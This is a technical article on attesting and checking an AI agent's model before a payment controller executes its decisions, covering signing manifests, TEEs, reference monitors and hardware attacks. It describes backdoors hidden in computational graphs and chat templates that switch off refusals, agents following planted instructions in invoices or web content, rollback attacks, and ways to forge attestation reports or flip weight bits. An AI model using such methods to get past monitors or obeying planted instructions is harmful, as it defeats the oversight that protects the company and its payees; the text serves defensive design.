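If an insider signs a rogue model in the company's name, the company can find the entry in the log, but someone has to look for it. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a log prevents an operator from deploying a malicious build and then hiding it, but doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software. The controller also has to demand proof that the model was logged, or an attacker with a stolen long-lived key could sign a model and never log it.

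### Revocation and rollback

With short-lived certificates, publishers don't have to keep a key safe for years, although an attacker who takes over the signer's account can still sign. If a long-lived key leaks, the publisher has to announce it, and every controller has to receive the announcement. Controllers that then reject everything signed with that key also reject the good models, unless a log or a trusted timestamp shows which signatures came before the leak.

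Revoking a key doesn't help when the key is secure but the model is flawed. Suppose the reviewers approve version 2 of the payment model and later find that certain invoices can cause it to change the payee. They approve version 3, but their signature on version 2 is still genuine. An attacker who controls the storage can restore version 2, which will pass the signature check (a rollback attack). A transparency log won't stop this, because version 2 is in the log too.

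Kliukovkin considers this attack in his proposal for a checking system for KServe, which is software for running models on clusters of machines. His design can pin the exact digest, so that only version 3 passes. It can also require the signed statement to include the expected model name and, where available, the version. The pin blocks a rollback as long as the attacker can't edit it, and the design assumes they can't. His proposal leaves open how to prove that a signature reflects the publisher's latest decision.

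Software update systems deal with this by signing a numbered list of the currently approved versions, with an expiry date. The controller remembers the highest number it has seen and refuses any list with a lower number. The expiry date limits how long an attacker can keep the controller on an old list by blocking the new one. If version 3 is worse than version 2, the company can go back by signing a new list, with a higher number, that names version 2's digest.

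An attacker who controls the storage can also delete a signature. In the strict mode of Kliukovkin's design, a missing signature stops the model from starting, just as a wrong one would. Deletion is also a problem for OpenSSF's planned version 2 of OMS, which would put all the claims about a model, including test results, into one file. Maruseac points out that with one claim per line, someone could delete a line and make a model that failed a test look like one that was never tested. A controller that requires a passing result for each test would refuse both models.

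### What the manifest has to cover

The reviewers also have to decide which parts of the agent their signature covers. Besides the weights, several other parts can change what it does:

| Component | Where it usually is | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model file | The numbers used in each calculation |
| Computational graph | Model file or program code | Which calculations happen, and in what order |
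| Tokenizer | Model file or a file beside it | How text becomes integers |
| Chat template | Model file or a file beside it | How messages and instructions become one input text |
| Adapter | Separate file, often from another supplier | Changes to the model's behaviour |
| Quantization settings | Often only partly recorded | How the full weights become compressed ones |
| System prompt | The agent's software | The agent's standing instructions |
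| Tools | Program code or an outside service | What the agent can read and do |

OMS can cover everything in a model's directory, but according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign only some items, such as the weights or a packaged program, while people keep editing the templates and metadata. The paper's attack works through the unsigned parts. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack.

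Separate signatures on a model and an adapter don't show that anyone approved the two together, so the manifest should list the combination. OpenSSF plans to extend signing to agents' instruction files, which needs few changes because the signing software already treats a model as a collection of files. The payment company can hash its own code for calling an outside fraud-scoring service, but it can't hash the program on the other company's server. The agent's memory changes with every invoice, so no digest approved in advance could match it.

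### Backdoors outside the weights

*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) showed that an attacker can place a backdoor in a model's computational graph without changing the trained weights. In the paper's tests, a trigger phrase switched off the model's refusals. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with Phi-3 mini and 70% with Llama 3.2 3B, while the original models complied with none. The paper's abstract gives 60%. Responses took only 1.2% longer, so a user would be unlikely to notice.

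The manifest here omits the graph. Schulz and colleagues write that traditional model checksums are ineffective against such changes, which is true of a checksum over the weights alone. But they used ONNX, which stores the graph explicitly, so a digest covering all of an ONNX model's files would change if the graph did. They recommend hashing or signing the full graph and keeping a public registry of approved graph digests.

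The chat template, which software uses to combine the system prompt and the user's messages into one text for the model, leaves a similar gap. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) treats it as a place for a backdoor that takes effect when the model runs. In GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, the template is in the same file as the weights but in a separate metadata section. Anyone who can edit the file can change the template without access to the training. The edit would change a digest of the whole file but not a digest of the weights alone, so the manifest needs an entry for the template or the whole file.

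### Signing one file and running another

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, often four instead of 16, so that a model fits on a smaller machine. The result is a new file with a new digest. The laboratory may have signed the original, but a third party often makes the version that people download.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained model files. It checked whether an outsider could repeat the quantization from the published information and get an identical file. None of the 198 recorded enough to do this, even though for up to 148 of them an outsider could get both the original weights and any calibration file, which shows which weights matter most. Only 19 named the version of the quantization software, and none fully recorded how the collection's maker had compiled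 it.

Such details matter because different processors and compilers round some calculations differently, which changes the stored weights. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four of the collections. With the information on the model's page, they recreated one. After they added a compiler setting and a list of the number format used for each block of weights, they recreated seven on an x86 processor, but they had to use the publisher's own calibration file. When they recomputed that file for one model from the same text, 141 of the 335 blocks of weights came out different. A complete manifest would include the digests of the original weights and the calibration file, as well as the software's exact settings.

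Repeating the quantization exposes any tampering by a third party who converted the file. If the manifest doesn't specify the quantization settings, untampered files can differ, and Liu and Tsai found that random-looking edits to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among those differences. A targeted edit escaped their statistical test altogether, and only an exact match ruled out tampering.

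An exact match doesn't help when the original weights are the problem. In a quantization attack, someone prepares weights that behave well at full precision and badly after compression. Nobody tampers with the conversion, so repeating it produces the same harmful file. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) gives a success rate of 88.7% for this kind of attack but cites no study for the figure, so it is weak evidence. The certified reference also needs a test result for the quantized file, so the payment company's reviewers should test the compressed version they plan to run and sign its digest.

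### A proposed chain from training data to output

Sharif's document proposes a way to connect all of these claims. The provider signs digests of the training data, the weights, the quantized file and the deployment, in that order, and then signs every answer the model gives. Each record contains the digest of the previous one, so an auditor can trace a single answer back to the training data.

The document is one author's proposal, not an IETF standard, although it has the IETF's name at the top. Anyone can submit such a draft, and each version lasts at most six months. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, expired on 2 October 2026. Liu and Tsai cite a revision from August.

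The first version relies heavily on the provider's word. In its example record for training data, the provider fills in and signs a field declaring that all the material is licensed and another counting suspicious documents. A TEE that measured the training would provide stronger evidence. For quantized models, the draft proposes a limit on how far each layer may differ from the original, but Liu and Tsai warn that a targeted edit can stay below such a limit. The revocation procedure covers the keys that sign answers but has no step for withdrawing a model found to be dangerous.

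The draft also has some of the gaps described above. Its digest of the original model covers only the weights, and its record of the architecture is a short label, so neither would reveal a backdoor in the graph. The quantized file has its own digest, which would cover a GGUF chat template. No record has a dedicated entry for the agent's system prompt or tools, so if someone replaced the payment agent's standing instructions, every digest from the training data to the deployment would still match.

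## Checking the model before carrying out its decision

The payment company now has a certified reference and a machine that can report what it has loaded. Each time the agent proposes a payment, the controller uses both to decide whether to allow it.

### The gate as a reference monitor

The controller is a reference monitor, a concept that computer security has used since the 1970s. A reference monitor is a checkpoint between programs and the resources they use. Every action has to pass through it, the programs it checks must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

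A company can easily miss a route around the gate. The payment agent can't reach the bank directly, but if it also has an email tool, it could ask an accountant to make a transfer, bypassing the controller. The company has to find every route from the agent to its money, then put a gate on each one or remove the tool that provides it.

In Omega, Bodea and colleagues close such routes by giving agents no network access of their own. To call a tool or contact another agent, an agent must go through the platform, which first checks the request against a policy. A policy can name the permitted tools, limit the number of calls or require the user's approval. In one example, a user asks for a guitar, and the agent reads a planted instruction that guitars must always be bought in pairs. A limit of one purchase blocks the second call, whatever the model outputs.

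Omega's design also protects the gate from the agents. Agents and models run at the processor's lowest privilege level, and the policy engine runs above them, where the hardware prevents agents from writing to it. The prototype that Bodea and colleagues tested didn't have this separation yet. From a separate measurement, they estimated that the separation would add at most 0.03% to the time an agent takes.

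However, Omega's trusted part is large. It includes a Linux system and an orchestrator written in Python, far more code than a reviewer could read closely. The monitor in Nguyen and Husain's prototype has only about 350 lines of Python, but it runs in the same process as the agents, so an attacker who can run code through an agent could rewrite the monitor.

The payment controller can come closer to meeting all three requirements because its job is narrower. It verifies signatures, compares digests and applies a few payment rules, and it can do this on a separate machine. Its size still includes the operating system and cryptographic library it depends on.

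### How many attacks a gate stopped in simulation

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organizations, each with agents for admissions, financial aid and other university offices. They ran 14 kinds of attack, using two of the organizations, and switched on the monitor's checks in stages.

Three of the attacks tested the check against approved versions. In one, the attacker replaced the registrar agent's model with GPT-3.5-Turbo. In another, they replaced a web-search tool with one that returned false content and an instruction to leak data. In the third, they added a hidden directive to an agent's system prompt.

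| Attack | Stopped without the comparison | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% of 75 trials | 100% of 75 trials |
| Tampering with the tool | 81% of 75 trials | 100% of 75 trials |
| Tampering with the system prompt | 27% of 67 trials | 100% of 75 trials |

The 75 trials for each attack covered five wordings, five agent models and three repeats. Framework errors removed eight of the baseline trials for the system prompt. The 81% for the tool was measured with the identity and certificate checks already on; with no defence at all, the figure was 79%. A panel of five language models voted on whether each attack had been stopped. Four were also agent models in the test, but the panel's votes agreed 96% of the time, so one biased judge would rarely have changed a result.

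Without the comparison, the figures depend on the agent models, most of which refused the poisoned tool's instruction because it was plainly harmful. No similar refusal could stop the model replacement, because GPT-3.5-Turbo simply did the registrar's job.

The 100% figures depend on a few lines of code that return the same result whatever the wording or the model, so 75 successes are not much stronger evidence than one. They show that the monitor blocks a mismatch in the values it compares. The monitor ran far too fast to have hashed a model, so it was not comparing weights. It also identified the tool by its module and function name, so a change to the function's code that kept both names might have passed.

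All eight organizations ran inside one process. The monitor made the comparison only for the first agent that a request reached. When that agent passed the request on, the monitor did not compare the next agent's model, tools or prompt, so an attacker could have replaced only the second agent and avoided the check. If the payment agent asks another agent for a supplier's account number, the controller needs evidence about both agents.

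The monitor also applied rules to every tool call, which raised the share of replayed transactions it stopped from 15% to 75%, and the share of unauthorized changes to another organization's records from 16% to 71%. Both fell short of 100% because a rule can only stop calls that match it. For example, some models left the transaction number out of the record, so the rule against replays could not detect the repeat. A payment controller can avoid this by requiring a fixed form for every proposal and rejecting any that lacks an invoice number.

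Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% to 84%, although Nguyen and Husain inferred some of those values from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 91% before. The checks made almost no difference to attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads, which failed 51% of the time without the checks and 52% with them.

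### Tying a decision to the model that made it

A monitor in the same process can inspect an agent directly, but the payment controller is on another machine and has only the messages it receives. Suppose the cloud provider runs the approved model, collects an attestation, and then sends the controller a payment proposal that the provider wrote itself. The attestation is valid and the proposal is in the right form, even though the model did not produce the proposal.

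Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, provide a way to connect the two. Their system lets several parties ask a language model about data they don't want to show each other. Because the parties don't trust the server, the model runs in a TEE, and a program inside it signs three records:

`model record = Sign( H(weights), challenge )`

`input record = Sign( H(input), challenge )`

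`inference record = Sign( H(system prompt, input record, model record, output), challenge )`

The program signs the inference record after the model has finished, with a key that the hardware protects. The record is evidence that this model, given this system prompt and this input, produced this output. Each item rules out a different attack on the payment system:

| Item in the record | What an attacker could do without it |
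|---|---|
| Model digest | Have another model write the proposal |
| System prompt | Run the approved model with instructions to favour one supplier |
| Input | Show the model a forged invoice and attach its answer to the real one |
| Output | Change the account number after the model has finished |
| Challenge | Submit last month's payment again |

The controller checks the record's signature and challenge, as it would for any attestation, and also recomputes the hashes. It can recompute the input's hash only if it has the input. The company can send it a copy of each invoice, but the input also includes the agent's memory of past payments. For data that the verifier can't see, Duddu and He assume that the owner has published a digest to compare with.

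The controller should also accept each challenge only once and take the payee and the amount from the signed output. If it read the amount from an unsigned field beside the output, an attacker could change that field without invalidating the signature.

An agent may call its model ten times before it proposes a payment. A signature on the last call covers all the text the model received in that call, including the results of earlier tool calls, but it doesn't show whether those results were genuine. To show that, the TEE would have to sign the tool results too, or run the whole agent.

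Signing adds very little time. Duddu and He hashed three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which took 58 to 65 seconds per model. They did this once, at start-up, and reused the digest for every answer. In a task that compared data from two to six parties, a hardware attestation took 6 to 11 milliseconds per party.

A second signing key, created inside the TEE, reduced this time to about half a millisecond. The hardware attests that key once, and the program then signs each answer with it. The private half of the key stays in protected memory, but an attacker who copied it could sign proposals from any model until the controller stopped accepting the key.

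### Omega's attested agent identity

Bodea and colleagues run both the agent's program and its model inside the TEE. Their attestation covers the agent's code, its model, any adapters, its policy and the platform underneath, which together make up the agent's identity. If the payment company switched adapters, the agent would have a new identity even though its main model was the same.

Measuring everything for each request would be slow. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent's own code 1.6 seconds, averaged over 100 runs. Most of what Omega measures doesn't change between requests, so it measures that part once and keeps the results in protected memory. For each new request it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, which adds about 0.2 seconds. It then combines these with the stored measurements and the user's challenge in one report.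 Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

They checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, the tool that Chantasantitam and colleagues used for theirs. The main property they proved can be written, slightly simplified, as:

`user accepts result d for request r, and r requires configuration c  ⇒  a genuine Omega instance had already computed d for r using c`

The configuration c includes the agent's code, model, data and policy. The proof also shows that an attacker who can read, change or drop any message on the network learns neither the request nor the result. The proof took about 200 seconds to run.

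The proof assumes that the AMD and Nvidia attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry where it gets its models. Bodea and colleagues modelled the initial attestation and the later requests separately. Their proof covers the protocol but not the program that implements it, so a bug in the Python orchestrator could still break the guarantee. The tests ran without trusted boot or the privilege levels, so the timings measure only part of the system, while the security argument applies to the full design.

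### How often to check

A signature on each decision doesn't mean that anyone has measured the model again. In Duddu and He's system, a record signed this afternoon can contain a digest computed this morning. The controller has to decide how often it wants each kind of evidence:

| When | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| At start-up | The wrong model or software | Any later change in memory |
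| Once per session | A machine that started with the wrong software | Changes during the session |
| At fixed intervals | Changes still present at the next check | Actions taken between checks |
| For each decision, with a stored digest | A proposal from elsewhere, or one that is altered or old | Changes to the weights since the last hash |
| For each decision, with a new hash | Changes to the weights since the last decision | A change made after the hash and undone before the next one |

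Computing a new hash for every decision is sometimes practical. If each hash takes a minute, 400 invoices a day would need six hours and 40 minutes of hashing. Few companies would want to wait a minute to check a €40 stationery order, but that wait is reasonable for a transfer of €500,000. The controller could rely on the stored digest for small payments and require a new hash above a set amount.

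#### Checks during operation in mobile networks

Mobile networks leave much less time for this check. Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) is a way to build them from different companies' components. Its controllers run third-party programs called xApps, which adjust the network within 10 milliseconds to one second. The network can verify an xApp's signature when an operator installs it, but existing O-RAN specifications don't define a way to check the xApp while it runs.

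Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, built such a check as one of three defences. The other two inspect messages and look for falsified network data. Together, the three added less than 80 milliseconds of delay in a network with 500 user devices.

The check on its own is faster. In *rApp/xApp Attestation*, Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026) sped up the earlier code and tested it on an xApp of about 10 megabytes. The controller sends a random seed, and the xApp hashes its own executable memory with that seed. The controller then hashes a stored copy with the same seed and compares the results. The check took less than 40 milliseconds on average over 50 rounds with each of four hash functions. That is longer than the network's fastest adjustments, so the check runs periodically, alongside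 the control work.

In the tests, the check detected changes to the program's code and newly injected code, but not a change outside the executable memory. Alimohammadi and colleagues exclude writable memory because its contents change legitimately while a program runs. Software normally loads a model's weights as data, so an attacker could change the weights of an AI-driven xApp and this check would probably still pass.

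Including the weights in the hash would also take longer. At 40 milliseconds per 10 megabytes, hashing a 14-gigabyte model would take nearly a minute. The prototype has no hardware root of trust either. The xApp computes its own hash, so the hash is weaker evidence than a report from a TEE.

#### MITRE's draft on continuous attestation

MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, has worked with two companies on a general scheme for repeated checks. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) object in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* that most attestation happens at start-up and assumes that nothing changes afterwards. The document, a draft for public review, sets requirements without prescribing particular products.

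The evidence has three layers. The platform layer covers the hardware and firmware. The image layer covers the software the operator meant to load, including model files. The system gathers this evidence at start-up and when parts of the software start or stop. The runtime layer covers the operating system's kernel and the running programs. By default, the system checks this layer every 60 seconds for altered kernel tables, unexpected programs and connections to unapproved addresses.

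A program inside the TEE, or next to it, compares the evidence with the expected values and sends only a signed verdict. Checking a kernel can involve gigabytes of memory, which would be impractical to send every minute and might expose private data. In the payment system, checking the evidence locally would move part of the verifier's work from the controller to the agent's machine. The controller would then have to check the identity of the program that issued the verdict.

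The verdict can be pass, alert or fail. If any layer fails, the machine is no longer trusted. An alert, which might come from a program behaving unusually, notifies the operator but leaves the machine trusted. The draft treats any mismatch in the platform or the image as a failure rather than an alert.

If checks run every 60 seconds, an attacker who changes something just after one has almost a minute before the next, and may escape detection by undoing the change in time. If the change lasts six seconds and the attacker doesn't know the schedule, a check that looks only at the current state has a 10% chance of catching it. But the runtime evidence also includes a log of every program the machine has loaded, which would still list the attacker's program at the next check.

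A bank transfer can usually wait a minute, so the controller could hold each payment until the next check passes. The check would catch any change that was still present or had left a trace in the log. An xApp that has to act within a second can't wait that long.

### Releasing keys only to attested machines

A company can also prevent an unapproved machine from running the model. It encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate key service. When a machine starts, it sends the service an attestation. The service checks the attestation and releases the key only if the machine is running approved software inside a genuine TEE. It encrypts the key so that only that TEE can read it.

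Schnabl and colleagues' audit system used the same idea to keep weights and test questions secret. The idea can also protect the weights against changes. With authenticated encryption, decryption fails if anyone has altered the stored file. An attacker without the key therefore can't substitute another model, but someone with the key can encrypt a poisoned one.

Key release controls which machines can load the model, while the controller at the payment gate decides which proposals to carry out. The payment company needs the controller's check even if it uses key release, because an approved machine can start correctly and send a bad proposal an hour later.

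In Spina and colleagues' scheme, when a check fails, the party that receives the verdicts can withdraw the machine's access to the key service and refuse to renew the credentials it uses to identify itself to other services. But withdrawing access doesn't erase a key already in the machine's memory. To limit the damage, the company can issue credentials that expire after a few minutes, so a machine that fails a check soon loses the ability to act.

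### Refusing to act or falling back

When a check fails, the simplest response is to refuse the action. This suits payments, since the controller can hold the invoice for an employee and the worst result is usually a late fee. But anyone who can make the check fail, perhaps by corrupting one byte of the model file or blocking the attestation messages, can stop the company's payments. The company therefore needs a way to pay urgent invoices by hand.

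Refusal is less suitable where doing nothing is also dangerous. If an agent regulates the cooling of a chemical plant, the gate can't just block its commands and leave the valves where they are. The gate needs a safe default, such as a fixed program that keeps the temperature within limits until an engineer arrives. O-RAN operators face a milder version of this problem, because the network has to keep working. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a range of responses, starting with removing the xApp from the control loop or restricting its permissions.

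The fallback must not be easier to attack than the system it replaces. Suppose the payment controller switched to version 2 of the model whenever version 3 failed its check. An attacker who knew of a flaw in version 2 could damage the file for version 3 and wait for the controller to switch, which would be a rollback attack. A fixed rule or a human employee is a safer fallback than an older model.

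The controller also needs a rule for missing reports. A network fault can delay a report, so it makes sense to retry a few times with new challenges. If no valid report arrives, the controller should treat the check as failed. Otherwise an attacker could get past the gate by blocking the report.

### The inference the gate relies on

When every check passes, the controller sends the money. In doing so it relies on an argument with three premises:

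1. The report is true of the running model.
2. The certified model is sound, meaning that it is fit to propose payments.
3. A sound model decides soundly in use.

If all three premises are true, the company would want to make the payment. The hash, the signatures and the challenge support only the first. The second has to be supported by the reviewers' tests and what they know about the training. The third depends on what happens after approval, including what is written on the invoices.

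Each premise can fail even when the digests match. An attacker might steal a signing key, the reviewers might approve a poisoned model, or a sound model might follow an instruction hidden in an invoice.

The chance of a bad payment is at most the sum of the chances that each premise fails. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 0.01%, 1% and 2%. The total is 3.01%, and perfect attestation would reduce it only to 3%. The company would gain more from testing the model better or adding payment rules to the controller. A cap of €5,000 and a list of known supplier accounts limit the loss from a bad proposal even when all three premises are false.

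## How a matching report can still be wrong

The controller pays on the assumption that the report describes the running model. This assumption can be wrong even when the controller does every check correctly. The weights can change after the machine has hashed them. An attacker can also steal the keys used to sign reports, or take over one of the parties the controller relies on.

### Changes between the check and the use

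The payment system normally hashes its model only at start-up, so the digest in a fresh report can be hours old. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

A TEE stops the cloud provider's software from writing to the weights during those hours. But TDX protects the virtual machine as a whole and does not isolate the programs inside it from one another in the same way. An attacker who exploits a bug in one of those programs may be able to overwrite the weights. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that such bugs are common in widely used libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow.

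The attacker can also change which model handles a request without altering any weights. Some services keep several models in memory, and a routing program sends each request to one of them. If the attacker diverts the company's invoices to a smaller model, the approved model's digest still matches.

Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, EVOLVE, ties each output to the program that produced it. Engineers had already done this for microcontrollers, but mostly with special hardware that servers lack. EVOLVE uses software instead. Before deployment, a compiler add-on rewrites the program so that calls whose destination isn't fixed in advance and most writes to memory go through a small monitor. The monitor is part of the virtual machine's firmware, which the TDX module measures.

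When a request names a model, the monitor lets only that model's code write to the area reserved for the answer. It also keeps four flags, which record that:

- the requested model's code started
- the code finished
- no write broke the monitor's rules
- no call broke them

The hardware-signed report includes the input, the output and the flags, and it is valid only if all four flags equal 1. If the smaller model tried to write the answer, the monitor would block the write and set the third flag to 0.

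The rules protect the input, the answer and the monitor's own records. They don't count a write to the weights as a violation, so a bug in the requested model's code could corrupt the weights and leave every flag at 1, unless the weights were in read-only memory. EVOLVE is therefore better evidence of which code produced an answer than of which weights that code used.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on an Intel TDX server with decision trees and small neural networks. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long with the trees and 2.13 times as long with the networks. In the worst case they took 3.73 times as long, but no request was delayed by more than 1.9 milliseconds. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so the slowdown is greatest for models that do little arithmetic between writes. Building the program also took 15% to 18% longer.

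The largest model was 29 megabytes, about a five-hundredth the size of a 14-gigabyte language model. Everything ran on the main processor, and the monitor can't detect writes by a GPU. The mathematical proofs cover only the monitor's functions that decide whether to allow a write or a call. The payment company can't use EVOLVE for its language model yet. It can reduce the risk that a matching report is wrong by computing the new hash after the agent proposes a large payment, and by keeping unnecessary programs out of the virtual machine.

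### Bits that flip in memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge and arrange the bits in rows. Repeatedly activating one row can drain charge from nearby rows until some of their bits flip. An attacker using this effect, called Rowhammer, accesses only their own memory, so rules about who may write to the weights don't prevent it. A monitor like EVOLVE wouldn't detect the change either, because no program writes to the weights.

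Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. They used an Nvidia RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of memory and error correction switched off, and found eight bits they could flip. They then arranged for another user's image-recognition model to occupy the memory around one of these bits. For each model they tried 50 positions, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst result:

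| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in the lowest mantissa bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

The test has 1,000 categories, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Another flip in the top exponent bit reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 0.02%.

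The two columns differ so much because of how a computer stores a 16-bit weight. Five of the bits form the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and ten form the mantissa, which sets its digits. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. A single weight of that size can dominate everything the model calculates afterwards.

A payment model with this damage would probably produce nonsense, which the controller would reject for not fitting the required form. The company would lose time rather than money. A bit flip that changed one specific behaviour would be more dangerous. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that planted backdoors by flipping bits in ordinary computer memory, but their own attack only reduced accuracy.

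The attacker must be able to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, as customers of some cloud services can. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an Nvidia A100 or a laptop RTX 3080, though other access patterns might cause them. Nvidia's confidential computing mode assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine, which prevents the memory sharing this attack requires.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data. It can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three can cause a wrong repair. It stops GPUHammer, but it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning tests by 3% to 10%.

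That defence is now weaker. Lin, Qu and colleagues (*GPUThor*, 2026) produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with error correction off, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack. The figure for an A5000 was about 378,000. Across four GPU models, they found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three.

They then switched error correction on. About once an hour, the A6000 suffered an error it couldn't repair, which put the GPU out of use until someone reset it. They also showed that an ordinary user could gain full control of the machine, which earlier GPU attacks had managed only with error correction off. An attacker with that control could rewrite the weights, and also the measuring program if it ran outside a TEE.

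Nvidia had recommended error correction as the main defence. Lin and colleagues reported the new attack to the company on 29 April 2026, and Nvidia asked them to keep it secret until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

Error correction is still worth having, because it repairs single bit flips and counts them. A sudden rise in that count would be a reason to stop payments and investigate. The company should also avoid sharing a GPU. Rehashing the weights in GPU memory would catch a flipped bit if the bit was still wrong at that moment.

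### Keys taken from the hardware

The controller accepts a report because only a genuine chip should hold the key that signs it. An attacker who extracts such a key can sign any digest without loading the approved model.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked Intel servers that had all the current security updates. They placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but this device cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts. Chuang and colleagues used it to recover the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, which let them sign false reports for both of Intel's TEEs, SGX and TDX.

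The weakness is that these servers always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same data, so an observer can recognize repeated values. Intel's older SGX design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel changed the encryption to protect up to a terabyte. It has told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory.

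According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of the forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating. A controller that checks every measurement against a reference value would have rejected that report, but the attacker could just as easily have copied in the approved values.

Chuang and colleagues also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed both checks while running a language-model application without TEE protection. *PAL\*M* ties the GPU to the virtual machine through the TDX report, so a forged TDX report would undermine that link too. On AMD's newer Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, the kind of key Duddu and He's system uses to sign each answer.

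All of this requires physical access to the server. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, and says that the technology is still not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix. According to slides by Sardar (2026), the attack has no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software and hardware flaws, so a company that watches only that catalogue would not have learned of it.

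Some blockchain services now check a machine's location or accept only listed processors. The payment controller could likewise accept reports only from chips in a data centre the company trusts. A key stolen from a server outside that data centre would then be useless. But the company would again have to trust the data centre's staff, and attestation was meant to reduce that trust.

#### An attack that needs only software

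Physical access isn't always necessary. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with AMD's current TEE for virtual machines. The TEE is supposed to withstand an attacker like theirs, who controls the server's main software and can replace its firmware.

AMD had designed these processors so that a break in old firmware wouldn't endanger newer versions. Each version gets a secret that the chip derives by repeated hashing, which in simplified form is:

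`secret(v − 1) = H( secret(v) )`

The chain starts from the root secret at version 255 and runs downwards. Someone with the secret for version 10 can calculate the one for version 9, but can't reverse the hash to find the one for version 11. An attacker with the root secret can calculate the secret for every version, and so can run old, flawed firmware and sign reports that show the machine as fully up to date.

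AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a vulnerability the company had already disclosed. That vulnerability dates from 2021 and is in code that AMD can't change after it makes the chip, so an attacker can still use it to reach the root secret, as Shen and Qin showed.

AMD has fixed several other software attacks on its TEE through updates, and a controller can normally protect itself by requiring a recent version. But on Milan it can't rely on the version in a report. Limiting payments to listed chips doesn't help if the attacker owns a listed server. The remedies Shen and Qin propose are changes to the hardware design, so the safest choice for the payment company is to refuse reports from Milan processors.

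### A compromised signer, verifier or firmware

An attacker who takes over the reviewers' signing process can sign the digest of a poisoned model. The model then passes the check because the report accurately gives the digest that was signed. A transparency log helps the company discover the attacker's signature later. Requiring signatures from two reviewers who keep their keys on separate machines makes the attack harder.

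An attacker who takes over the controller can skip the comparison and send the money, because the controller holds the bank credentials. The company can have another machine attest the controller, but it also needs a limit that the controller can't change, such as a bank rule that an employee must approve any transfer above €5,000. A central verification service carries a larger risk, because an attacker who compromised it could send false verdicts to every controller that relies on it.

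Firmware runs before the operating system, so a malicious version can deceive the security software that starts later. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents an October demonstration, carried out with Nvidia, of how compromised AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without being detected by traditional security controls. Eclypsium sells protection for AI infrastructure, so independent confirmation would be stronger evidence. The claim also concerns traditional controls, which often run on the operating system. Measured boot records the firmware before the operating system starts, so it might detect a change that those controls miss.

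A matching report is reliable only if the code that takes the first measurement is sound. Shen and Qin used a flaw in that code to run their own firmware on the processor's security chip while the rest of the server started normally. They installed the firmware through the server's remote-management system, without opening the case. A dishonest supplier could deliver a machine in this state. AMD advises securing the memory chip that holds the firmware, which an owner can do by reinstalling an official copy.

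The company can use the attacker's level of access to decide how much to rely on a matching digest:

| What the attacker has | Does the check still hold? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Write access to the stored model file | Yes, the digest won't match | The hash at start-up |
| Control of the cloud provider's software, with sound hardware | Yes, for the model as loaded | A TEE and a fresh challenge |
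| Code running inside the agent's virtual machine | Only for the moment of the hash | A new hash before large payments |
| Programs on the same GPU, with error correction off | Only for the moment of the hash | Error correction and an unshared GPU |
| Programs on the same GPU, with error correction on | Against single flips, but GPUThor defeated it on an A6000 | An unshared GPU and new hashes |
| Control of the software and firmware on an AMD EPYC Milan server | No, reports can be false | Refusing reports from that generation |
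| Physical access to an affected Intel server | No, reports can be false | Accepting only listed chips in trusted buildings |
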